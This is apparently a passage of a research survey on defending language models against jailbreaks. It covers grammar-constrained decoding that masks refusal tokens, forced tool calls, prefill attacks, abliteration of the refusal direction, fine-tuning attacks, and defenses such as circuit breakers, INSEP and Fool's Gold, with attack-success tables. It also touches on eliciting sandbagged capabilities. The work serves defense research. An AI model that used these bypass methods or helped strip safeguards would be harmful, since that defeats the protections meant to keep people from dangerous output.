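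Constrained decoding prevents these errors with a completion engine. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes how the engine checks, for each token in the vocabulary, whether adding it to the text so far would still satisfy the rule. The software then forbids (masks) the tokens that fail. The rule is often a grammar, a formal description of which sequences are valid. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the company compiles each customer's schema into such a grammar.

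Function calling works similarly. The model names a function, such as one that sends an email, and supplies its arguments. The surrounding software then runs it. A grammar can guarantee that the function exists and that the arguments have the right types. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) measured the benefit on small Qwen3 models that had to pick a tool from a list of ten or answer "None". On English requests that needed a tool, the smallest model chose correctly 16.5% of the time when it could write any one-line answer and 43.0% when a grammar limited it to the listed answers.

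In the same experiment, no listed tool was suitable for half of the requests, so the right answer was to decline. The grammar always permitted "None", yet compared with free generation it clearly reduced correct declining in four of six combinations of model and language, by as much as 29.5 points. Declining to call a tool isn't a safety refusal, but the result suggests that a constraint can make a model decline less often even when declining is still permitted. A grammar also determines where a reply stops, and Lee found that this has its own effect. For the smallest model in Korean, cutting replies off after one line lowered the score by 20.0 points, and adding the list of permitted answers restored 19.5. A safety test that only compares constrained with free replies would not separate the two effects.

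### The arithmetic of masking

At step t, let P(v) be the model's probability for token v and Aₜ the set of permitted tokens. For a permitted token, masking gives

P′(v) = P(v) / Σ P(u), summing over every u in Aₜ

and every other token gets zero. Dividing by the sum preserves the ratios between permitted tokens. A defense that only makes refusal more likely therefore changes the part of the distribution that the mask throws away.

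To see how much this matters, treat the whole reply as one choice among three outcomes. The probabilities here are invented.

| Model | Refusal | Harmful text | Incoherent text | Harmful text once refusal is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.75 |
| Stronger refusal training | 0.998 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 0.75 |
| Rerouting | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.10 |

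In the first row, forbidding refusal leaves a total probability of 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.02, and harmful text makes up 0.015 / 0.02 = 75% of it. Stronger refusal training makes harmful replies ten times rarer in ordinary use, but their share once refusal is forbidden is still 75%. Rerouting, which disrupts the internal states behind harmful text, also leaves 0.02, but harmful text makes up only 0.002 / 0.02 = 10% of it. Without a constraint, the second and third models would look almost equally safe, with harmful text in 0.15% and 0.2% of replies.

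Real software masks one token at a time, which can be worse for the defender than generating complete replies and discarding the refusals. Suppose a model has two equally likely first tokens, A and B. After A, it refuses 99% of the time and writes harmful text 1% of the time. After B, it writes harmful text 20% of the time and nonsense 80% of the time. If refusals are discarded from complete replies, 0.105 / 0.505, or about 21%, of the remaining replies are harmful. But if the mask allows both A and B, it blocks the refusal only after the first token has been chosen. Every reply that starts with A then becomes harmful, and the total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%.

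### Refusal training under a constraint

An experiment on malicious software supports this reasoning. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) trained three small models and tested them with and without a rule that limits output to program code. One kind of training taught the model to rank a refusal above a harmful program. The other taught it to rank a refusal first, harmless code second and a harmful program last. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) on two sets of requests.

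| Model | Decoding | No extra training | Refusals only | Refusals and harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Free | 28.4% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Code only | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Free | 71.9% | 34.3% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code only | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Free | 54.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Code only | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

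On Qwen2.5-Coder, training on refusals removed most of the harmful output in free generation but almost none of it under the constraint. It helped more on the other two models, probably because each training pair contrasted a refusal with a harmful program. This can make the refusal more likely and also make the harmful program less likely relative to other code.

The second kind of training works because it gives the model something safe to write that the rule allows. Zhang, Lu and Li paired each malicious request with five unrelated pieces of ordinary code, because an attacker could rewrite the rule to exclude any single stock reply. To test this, they had another language model revise the rule for up to ten rounds, trying to exclude the harmless code it saw. The ASR stayed below 13% on all three models. Ordinary programming performance dropped only slightly for the Qwen models, but the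 share of test problems Llama-3-8B solved on the first try fell from 53.7% to 46.9%.

This training acts on the model's outputs, and Zhang, Lu and Li did not test any defense that works on activations. Such a defense would need to match their results when the attacker constrains the output, at least for code.

### Ending the answer or spoiling it

A model ends its reply by producing an end token. A grammar can forbid that token until the required structure is complete, so training a model to stop early can fail in the same way as training it to refuse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point about the end token in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, but wrongly describe circuit breakers as training the model to end its answer. Zou and colleagues left that idea to future work, and the rerouting loss doesn't favor any particular token.

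This difference favors rerouting, because if the model has to keep writing, its disrupted activations can still spoil what it writes. A grammar guarantees that a field contains text of the right type, not that the text makes sense, so an attacker might get a correctly formatted file full of nonsense from a rerouted model. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* makes the same distinction for ordinary tasks, noting that valid JSON doesn't help if the model has misunderstood the request.

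The protection shrinks if the rule also excludes nonsense. If the rule in the example above also rejected nine tenths of the incoherent replies, harmful text would rise from 10% of the accepted replies to 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.0018), or about 53%. A free-text field accepts almost any string of words, so it would filter out little gibberish. The grammar of a programming language would filter out much more. Rerouting should therefore help most when the rule leaves the model room to write prose, though nobody has compared the two cases directly.

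### Separating the attacker's words from the model's

If the attacker's rule permits only one token at a step, the attacker has effectively written that token, and any model would produce it. If the rule permits several tokens but all of them are harmful, the model's choice among them provides little evidence about the model. A harmful token is evidence about a defense only if the rule also allowed a harmless alternative.

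A judge scoring the complete reply may call it harmful because of text that the attacker put there. But that text gives the attacker nothing new, since anyone who can write it into a rule already has it. A careful evaluation would mark which tokens the rule forced and judge only the information the model added, using the forced text as context.

If models with and without a defense are tested under the same rule, the forced words are identical, so any drop in the success rate has to come from words the model chose. The defended model's remaining success rate is harder to interpret because the judge may still be counting forced text.

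### Forced function calls

Forced function calls give the attacker a little of this control. Anthropic's *Define tools* says that when a customer requires a tool call, the interface prefills the start of the reply, so the model can't write an explanation before the call.

Zou and colleagues wrote 100 requests for harmful actions in areas such as fraud, cybercrime, disinformation and harassment, each with definitions of the functions the model could call. In the ordinary setting, the model, Llama-3-8B, decided whether to call a function. In the forced setting, its reply had to begin with the function's name, but it still chose the arguments. GPT-4-turbo judged whether the model had complied.

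| Defense | Complied when free to decline | Complied when forced to call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 82% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 29% | 78% |
| Rerouting | 8% | 14% |

The safety instruction halved compliance when the model could decline but had almost no effect when it couldn't. The masking calculation predicts this pattern for a defense that mainly makes refusal more likely. Rerouting lost only 6 points when the model couldn't decline. The function's name gives little indication of what the call will do, so most of the harm has to come from the arguments. The model wrote those itself, so the test measures the defense fairly well.

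The rerouted model was no worse at ordinary function calling. It scored 76.0 on a standard test, compared with 74.8 for the original and 72.0 with the safety instruction.

The test has two limitations. Zou and colleagues had added harmful function calls to the rerouting data, so the model had trained on the same kind of output it was tested on. They also forced only the function name, which makes the attack closer to a short prefill than to a constraint on every token. A model could presumably still have filled the arguments with a refusal or harmless values.

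### Rerouting under a grammar

*When Grammar Guides the Attack*, presented at a security conference in November 2026, reports the only published test of a circuit breaker under a longer-lasting constraint. The test ran the original Llama-3-8B and the published rerouted version on 50 harmful requests, using a grammar, a disguised prompt, or both. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Attack | ASR without rerouting | ASR with rerouting |
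|---|---|---|
| Disguised prompt | 82% | 6% |
| Grammar constraint | 84% | 32% |
| Both | 94% | 78% |

Rerouting prevented 26 of the 42 successes under the grammar alone. The same rule applied to both models, so this drop reflects a real difference in what they wrote. It is also consistent with the idea that spoiled content remains a defense after refusal becomes impossible. But when the researchers added the disguise, rerouting prevented only 8 of 47 successes.

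With 50 requests, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 21% to 46% for the 32% figure and roughly 65% to 87% for the 78% figure. The sample is large enough to show that the combination is much stronger than the constraint alone on this model, but not how a larger or newer model would behave. The published rates also don't separate forced words from free ones, so some of the remaining 32% could be the attacker's own text.

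Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that the disguise keeps the model out of the harmful states that rerouting disrupts, and the grammar then commits it to a harmful answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because rerouting stopped nearly all attacks that used the disguise without the grammar. The rerouted model might have been refusing many of those disguised requests, since its training data included refusals that it was meant to preserve. If so, the disruption was contributing little, and a grammar that blocked the refusals would have let the attacks through. Counting the refusals and the garbled replies separately would test this.

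The researchers also tested ordinary structured output on 200 harmless schemas at four difficulty levels. The rerouted model's replies were valid about as often as the original's, with 74% against 76% on the easy schemas and 54% against 48% on the hard ones. But validity concerns only the format, so a rerouted model that filled a harmless form with nonsense could still score well.

### Keeping refusal possible

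Zhang, Li and colleagues propose the most direct remedy, refusal tokens that no grammar can mask. In the masking example, leaving refusal available at its original probability of 0.98 would keep harmful text at 0.015. This helps only while the model is still likely to refuse. Forced text that weakens the refusal signal, as a prefill does, would also make the model less likely to use the exempt tokens, so a defense that restores the signal would complement them.

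Large providers already let refusals override the format. When OpenAI launched structured outputs in 2024, it added a separate field for refusals, and *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* said the model could still refuse an unsafe request. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* still warns developers that a refusal may not match their schema. At Anthropic, a refusal "takes precedence over schema constraints". Neither company explains how the exception works inside the decoder. Anthropic also applies the grammar only to the final answer, so a model with reasoning turned on can consider the request before the constraint starts.

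A provider can also halt generation from outside the decoder, because a grammar controls which token comes next but can't make the server compute another one. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that stop a reply partway through, starting with the Claude 4 models. The customer receives the text so far and a "refusal" label, and Anthropic now adds the policy category involved. Anthropic uses the same label when Claude declines a structured request, so customers can't readily tell how much protection comes from the model and how much from the classifiers. A probe on activations could trigger the halt in the same way, but it would have to recognize harmful content in JSON fields or code, which may look quite different from the prose answers that most probes are trained on.

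Defenders can also use masking. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) considers a system that forces a refusal whenever a classifier flags the request, and proves that this system makes the same safety decisions as the classifier, including all its mistakes. For this defense to work, the provider's masking rule would have to override the customer's.

Checking the grammars that customers submit is less reliable. In tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues on three hosted models, a filter that checked the schema cut the average success rate of a simple attack from 95.8% to 7.9%. A more elaborate attack still succeeded 75.8% of the time on GPT-4o when the filter checked the request and the schema together. Some constraints contain nothing for a filter to find. The malicious-software experiment used an ordinary programming grammar, which excluded refusals because they aren't code.

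Anthropic restricts schemas. For example, it allows at most 24 optional fields per request and rejects schemas that refer to themselves or set a minimum text length. The limit on optional fields exists to keep compilation fast. The ban on minimum lengths might incidentally make it easier for a model to leave a field nearly empty, but nobody has tested these restrictions as safety measures.

### Withholding the controls

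A provider could instead refuse to offer some controls. Anthropic has withdrawn prefilling from most of its newer models and doesn't allow prefills together with JSON outputs on the models that still accept them. Structured outputs for Claude on Google Cloud are off until an organization's policy allows them, according to Google's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*. Google gives no reason, so this may be ordinary administration rather than a safety decision.

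Removing constrained decoding altogether would force software that depends on valid replies to go back to checking and retrying them. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that the benefits go beyond formatting. It proves that a constraint doesn't harm the output when the prompt and the expected format stay the same, and it reports gains on tasks from standard reasoning tests to competition problems. A more practical policy is to offer a limited set of formats, always permit refusal and monitor the output from outside.

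These remedies protect only models that a provider runs. Someone with an open-weight model controls the sampling software and can mask a token meant to be unmaskable or delete the monitor. Only protection built into the weights can help against that person, and only if the weights stay unchanged.

### Defenses that nobody has tested this way

Rerouting is the only activation-based defense discussed so far that has a published test under a constraint lasting the whole reply. No such test has been published for RepBend, ReFAT, DeepRefusal, latent adversarial training, HARC, activation consistency training, CAST, AlphaSteer, J-Anchor or Any-Depth Alignment. Some of their developers tried CodeAttack, which asks for an answer in code but leaves the model free to refuse in words.

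The masking calculation suggests that the defenses most at risk are those designed to produce refusals, which include ReFAT, DeepRefusal, CAST, AlphaSteer and J-Anchor. Forbidding refusal could remove most of their benefit. HARC has the same weakness to the extent that it works by strengthening the refusal signal. J-Anchor might keep some protection if its corrections also disrupt the text, as the results with random directions on Gemma 4 suggest they may. Activation consistency training returns the model to the state it enters after a plain harmful request. That state normally leads to a refusal, but its effect when the model cannot refuse is unknown.

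RepBend and latent adversarial training have better prospects. RepBend pushes harmful activations away from their original values, and latent adversarial training teaches the model to make the harmful answers in its training data less likely. Both could therefore change the relative likelihood of the replies that a rule still permits.

Any-Depth Alignment doesn't need the constrained reply to contain a refusal. The lookahead version generates text on a hidden copy, where the provider's software can leave out the customer's grammar, and the probe version generates no text. Either could stop a constrained answer from outside, provided that the inserted header still separates harmful from harmless text when the answer so far is half-finished JSON.

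## Do these defenses survive an attacker who holds the weights?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls its decoding and can leave out any defense that acts only at run time, such as J-Anchor's corrections or Any-Depth Alignment's checks. Struppek and colleagues note that the same is true of input and output filters. Defenses that developers trained into the weights, such as circuit breakers or persistent refusal, can't be left out this way, but the attacker can change the weights.

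*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that versions edited to remove refusals appear within days of nearly every popular model release. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that the newer ones were not uniformly harder to edit.

A trained-in defense also helps only if the undefended version stays private. Most experiments add a defense to a model that is already public, so an attacker could download the original. The results matter mainly to developers who could add a defense before a model's first release.

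### Circuit breakers under a worst-case test

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) reached a 100% attack success rate (ASR) against both published rerouted models by optimizing the vectors that represent the input tokens. Zou and colleagues had reported ASRs of 9.6% for Llama-3-8B and 15.7% for Mistral-7B for the same models.

This attacker is much stronger than one who writes a prefill. Text can only supply one fixed vector per vocabulary token, while the optimized inputs can be vectors that no text produces. The attack also adapts to each request and counted as successful if any of 20 responses was harmful. Without the repeated responses, the ASR was 51.7% on Llama-3 and 57.2% on Mistral. The full attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so it can't rank defenses. Schwinn and Geisler call the threat unrealistic for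 proprietary models and use the test as a sanity check on unusually strong claims.

The result shows that rerouted weights can still produce harmful answers from some starting point, which undermines the idea that every route to a harmful answer passes through states that rerouting disrupts. It doesn't show that a prefill can reach such a starting point, and rerouting withstood Yang and colleagues' 500-token prefills. But the jump from 9.6% to 100% came from a more intensive search, and nobody has published a comparable search over prefills.

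### Abilities held back, not erased

An August 2026 study, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, gives more direct evidence that the ability survives in its password-locked models. A fixed correction to the activations recovered 99% of the accuracy lost when the password was missing, but it recovered nothing (−11%) once rerouting was added. With rerouting in place, more elaborate fixed corrections recovered at most 2%, and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. Removing the rerouting adapter restored the original password-locked behavior.

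According to the study, this happens because rerouting acts again each time the model processes text, so later layers disrupt whatever an earlier correction repaired. That may also explain why Schwinn and Geisler's attack succeeded, since it fits a new input to each request.

On a rerouted model from another research group, the correction appeared to recover 89% of the lost accuracy when the test scored only the answer token. But much of the freely written text was incoherent, and recovery was 35% when only coherent answers counted. Rerouting therefore resists several fixed interventions that take little compute, at least on these tasks. The experiments used artificially hidden abilities rather than harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about how many attackers rerouting would stop.

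### When the attacker removes refusal

In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) tested published defenses on Llama-3-8B against attackers who remove refusal. Their own defense makes a few neurons add a large signal, perpendicular to the refusal direction, whenever a prompt looks harmful. An attacker who compares average activations then tends to find this decoy instead.

| Defense | ASR, standard removal | ASR, repeated re-estimation | ASR, automated tool | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
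|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | not reported | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| Rerouting | 1.1% | 75% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 58% | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 60% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| LAT | 6.8% | not reported | 82.3% | 20.8% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 65% | 18.0% | 91.6% |

Rerouting is nearly perfect against the standard attack, but it fails on most requests once the attacker re-estimates the direction on the defended model. Every defense in the comparison had an attack success rate of at least 58% in that test. The decoy defense's re-estimation result comes from a variant with more varied decoys than the one in the other columns.

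Rerouting's good results on Llama-3 may not carry over to other models. The standard attack still succeeded on 77.6% of requests to a rerouted Qwen3-8B and 65.0% to a rerouted Gemma-2-9B, compared with 90.7% and 66.5% without a defense. The attack never succeeded on a rerouted Yi-1.5-9B, but that model complied with 50.3% of harmful requests when simply asked, up from 27.0% before the training. Muhamed and colleagues tried only three to five settings for each defense on each model, so better tuning might help.

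### Combining a prefill with an edit

Someone with the weights can remove refusal and write the model's opening words. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) ran one of the few tests of both attacks together in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They used Llama models with SEAM and TAR, two safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on one benchmark.

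| Model and safeguard | No attack | Prefill | Weight edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, none | 16% | 37% | 59% | 89% |
| 3B, SEAM | 3% | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| 3B, TAR | 6% | 3% | 22% | 13% |
| 8B, none | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| 8B, SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| 8B, TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

On the 3-billion-parameter model, combining the edit with the prefill is far stronger than either attack alone, except against TAR. On the larger model, nearly all of the combined attack's success comes from the edit. The comparison favors editing because a request counted as a success if any of up to 96 edited versions complied, while the prefill was one generic sentence.

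TAR's low rates came with a large drop in the 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU score, from 68.0 to 47.4. The paper also gives conflicting HarmBench figures for the edit against this model, 33% in one place and 77% in another, so the model's resistance to the edit is uncertain.

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates the removal of refusal during training and makes harmful answers less likely after that removal. On a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, ART reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 20% to 5% for prefills, from 93% to 49% for edits, and from 96% to 67% for both together. Refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 11%.

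### How INSEP hides the refusal direction

INSEP, which Brugere and colleagues published in November 2026, tries to keep the attacker from getting a useful estimate of the refusal direction. If activations on harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the estimated direction, removing that direction takes away little of what the model uses to refuse.

Let p be the component of an activation along the estimated direction, read at the last token of the prompt. The separability of the two groups at one layer is

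d = (mean of p on harmful − mean of p on harmless)² / (variance of p on harmful + variance of p on harmless)

Suppose the means are 5 and 1 and both variances are 2. Then d = (5 − 1)² / (2 + 2) = 4. Halving every activation gives means of 2.5 and 0.5 and variances of 0.5, so d is still 4, and shrinking the activations doesn't lower d. Moving the means to 3 and 2.5 while keeping both variances at 2 lowers d to 0.25 / 4, or about 0.06.

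INSEP re-estimates the direction for every training batch, as an attacker would on the finished model. At each step it also picks the harmful and harmless prompts that are easiest to tell apart. By default, it works on the layer where d is highest.

Reducing d alone could destroy the model's ability to refuse, so the full loss has three more terms:

L = 4 · d/d₀ + 4R + 2C + 2P

Here d₀ is the separability before training. R trains the model to reproduce its own earlier refusals, and C does the same for its answers to harmless prompts. P trains it to refuse after an affirmative opening, as in Qi and colleagues' harmful-prefix training, but the openings are short friendly phrases instead of partial harmful answers. Together, these terms push the model to base refusal on features of its activations that the attacker misses by comparing averages.

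### The INSEP benchmark

Brugere and colleagues benchmarked seven defenses on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using four weight edits and a short prefill attack. The defenses were INSEP, rerouting, LAT, ART, ReFAT, Booster (a defense against harmful fine-tuning) and AMRA. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) introduced AMRA, which replaces the activations that trigger refusal with random substitutes that later layers can still decode.

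The table gives average harm scores under prefills, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | None | INSEP | Rerouting | LAT | ART | AMRA | Booster | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.448 | 0.015 | 0.117 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.426 | 0.347 | 0.486 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.289 | 0.003 | 0.276 | 0.001 | 0.233 | 0.007 | 0.342 | 0.528 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.090 | 0.006 | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.210 | 0.006 | 0.074 | 0.149 |
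| Mistral-7B | 0.773 | 0.231 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.342 | 0.668 | 0.148 | 0.636 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.101 | 0.022 | 0.098 | 0.002 | 0.302 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.528 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.442 | 0.002 | 0.157 | 0.001 | 0.417 | 0.008 | 0.254 | 0.682 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.090 | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.002 | 0.384 | not run | 0.418 | 0.511 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.475 | 0.006 | 0.475 | 0.003 | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.403 | 0.500 |
| Average | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.161 | 0.003 | 0.286 | 0.200 | 0.273 | 0.503 |

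ReFAT made prefills more harmful on seven of the eight models, which fits Xie and colleagues' finding that training with the refusal direction removed doesn't protect against a forced opening. Rerouting had almost no effect on four models, again with its published settings.

LAT has the lowest score on every model, but some of the low scores in the table come from models that refuse too much or write nonsense. The next table shows averages over all eight models, or seven for AMRA, with the worst model in parentheses. The last column gives the average harm score under the weight edit that worked best against each defense.

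| Defense | Coherent replies | Harmless prompts refused | Harm, strongest edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% (99.0%) | 6.1% (10.3%) | 0.820 |
| INSEP | 98.4% (95.4%) | 10.5% (21.7%) | 0.113 |
| Rerouting | 89.8% (62.1%) | 11.4% (25.4%) | 0.571 |
| LAT | 88.5% (65.8%) | 24.0% (86.8%) | 0.506 |
| ART | 98.1% (97.0%) | 8.0% (17.0%) | 0.386 |
| AMRA | 61.2% (18.6%) | 24.9% (45.5%) | 0.215 |
| Booster | 88.3% (10.3%) | 9.4% (30.3%) | 0.645 |
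| ReFAT | 98.5% (97.5%) | 5.0% (7.2%) | 0.704 |

INSEP has the best overall balance, although it roughly doubled the share of harmless prompts refused on Phi-4, from 10.3% to 21.7%. LAT can be the better choice against prefills alone. On Mistral-7B, LAT had a prefill harm score of 0.008, compared with 0.231 for INSEP, and its replies were fully coherent with almost no extra over-refusal. The same LAT model scored 0.845 under an automated weight edit, so the better defense depends on whether the attacker can edit the model.

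### What protects against the prefill

None of the other defenses has a term like P, so the prefill comparison partly measures which defenses were trained for that test. When Brugere and colleagues added P to ReFAT on Qwen2.5-7B, ReFAT's prefill harm score fell from 0.532 to 0.199. They also retrained INSEP on that model with individual terms removed.

| Version | Harm, prefill | Harm, standard weight edit | Coherent replies | Harmless prompts refused |
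|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.101 | 0.801 | 99.0% | 5.1% |
| Full INSEP | 0.022 | 0.052 | 100% | 6.7% |
| No separability term | 0.010 | 0.381 | 99.6% | 4.8% |
| No prefill term | 0.062 | 0.270 | 99.6% | 5.9% |
| No term for harmless answers | 0.010 | 0.030 | 58.7% | 29.2% |

Making the activations overlap didn't help against prefills here, where the score was slightly lower without that term, but it matters a great deal against weight edits. DeepRefusal's two parts showed a similar division. INSEP's parts are less separate, since the prefill term also helped against the edit. Leaving out the term for harmless answers produced the lowest edit score in the table and badly damaged the model.

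The benchmark used only short prefills, so INSEP has no published result against a prefill of hundreds of tokens. INSEP is weaker when the attacker estimates the direction at other token positions. On Llama-3.2-1B, the worst-case harm score under such an attacker was 0.328 for standard INSEP and 0.133 for a version trained on the last five positions, compared with 0.795 without a defense.

### Does hiding the signal blind the defender too?

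Many of the other defenses rely on detecting harmfulness or refusal in the activations. INSEP is designed to make harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart, so it conflicts with some of the other methods, but not all of them.

Brugere and colleagues used AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well activations at one layer of Llama-3.2-1B separated harmful from harmless prompts. The AUC along the estimated refusal direction fell from 0.997 to 0.488, but a linear classifier trained on the whole activation still reached 0.999. Removing the direction this classifier uses produced almost no harmful output, with a score of 0.036. Information about harm can therefore remain readable even when an attacker has no easy way to use it to disable refusal.

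That helps probes, which a provider could retrain on the defended model. But the classifier may be detecting little more than the topic. The same direction already separated the prompts at the original model's first layer, and the harmless prompts in INSEP's training data are ordinary instructions on unrelated subjects. A monitor also has to separate harmful from harmless text on the same subject, and this test doesn't show that it could. The distance a linear classifier can use to separate the two groups fell from 18.6 to 4.7 during training, so an attacker might need to alter a harmful prompt less to get it classified as harmless.

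INSEP is a bigger problem for methods that depend on average differences. The difference-of-means version of J-Anchor would probably lose much of its signal. HARC conflicts with INSEP because it trains activations on harmful prompts to line up with a refusal direction, while INSEP penalizes separation along one. The effect on J-Anchor's usual word-based directions is harder to predict, because INSEP changes readings at the end of the prompt and nobody has measured what happens to the harmfulness signal during the reply.

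The conflict mostly affects companies that publish a model's weights and also host the model with a monitor. They could avoid it by hosting a version without INSEP, as long as that version's weights never leak.

### Fine-tuning removes all of them

INSEP's benchmark leaves out attackers who retrain the model on harmful examples. Brugere and colleagues concluded from a small side test that this attack defeats all the defenses about equally, so it doesn't distinguish between them. After 100 training steps on Llama-3.2-1B, the harm score was 0.727 for the undefended model, 0.717 for INSEP, 0.705 for rerouting, and between 0.716 and 0.790 for the other defenses.

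This result seems to conflict with the password experiments, where fine-tuning recovered little from a rerouted model. But the two experiments used different tasks and training, and the 100-step test is closer to what a malicious user would do. Fine-tuning takes more effort than writing a one-sentence prefill, because it requires harmful examples and some computing power. Weight-level defenses can still make attacks harder for people who would only try a prefill or a ready-made editing tool.

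### Unreliable answers instead of refusals

Russinovich assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusal. His method, Fool's Gold, trains a model to behave normally until someone edits it to remove refusal, and then to give fluent answers with a critical detail wrong. It met its targets on seven of eight models. On those seven, a judge found a fatal flaw in 51% to 90% of the edited models' answers to new hazardous requests.

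An attacker can compare many answers to find the errors. On Qwen3-14B, combining 64 answers produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of prompts, and the rate was considerably higher for some other models. An attacker able to check each detail could get a correct procedure for 41.7% of prompts. False instructions about chemicals can also be dangerous, and Russinovich acknowledges that safe deployment would need better control over what the decoys contain.

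Fool's Gold leaves the unedited model's behavior unchanged, so by design it doesn't stop ordinary jailbreaks. A prefill that works on the unedited model would presumably still get accurate answers. A developer would therefore need a separate defense against prefills.
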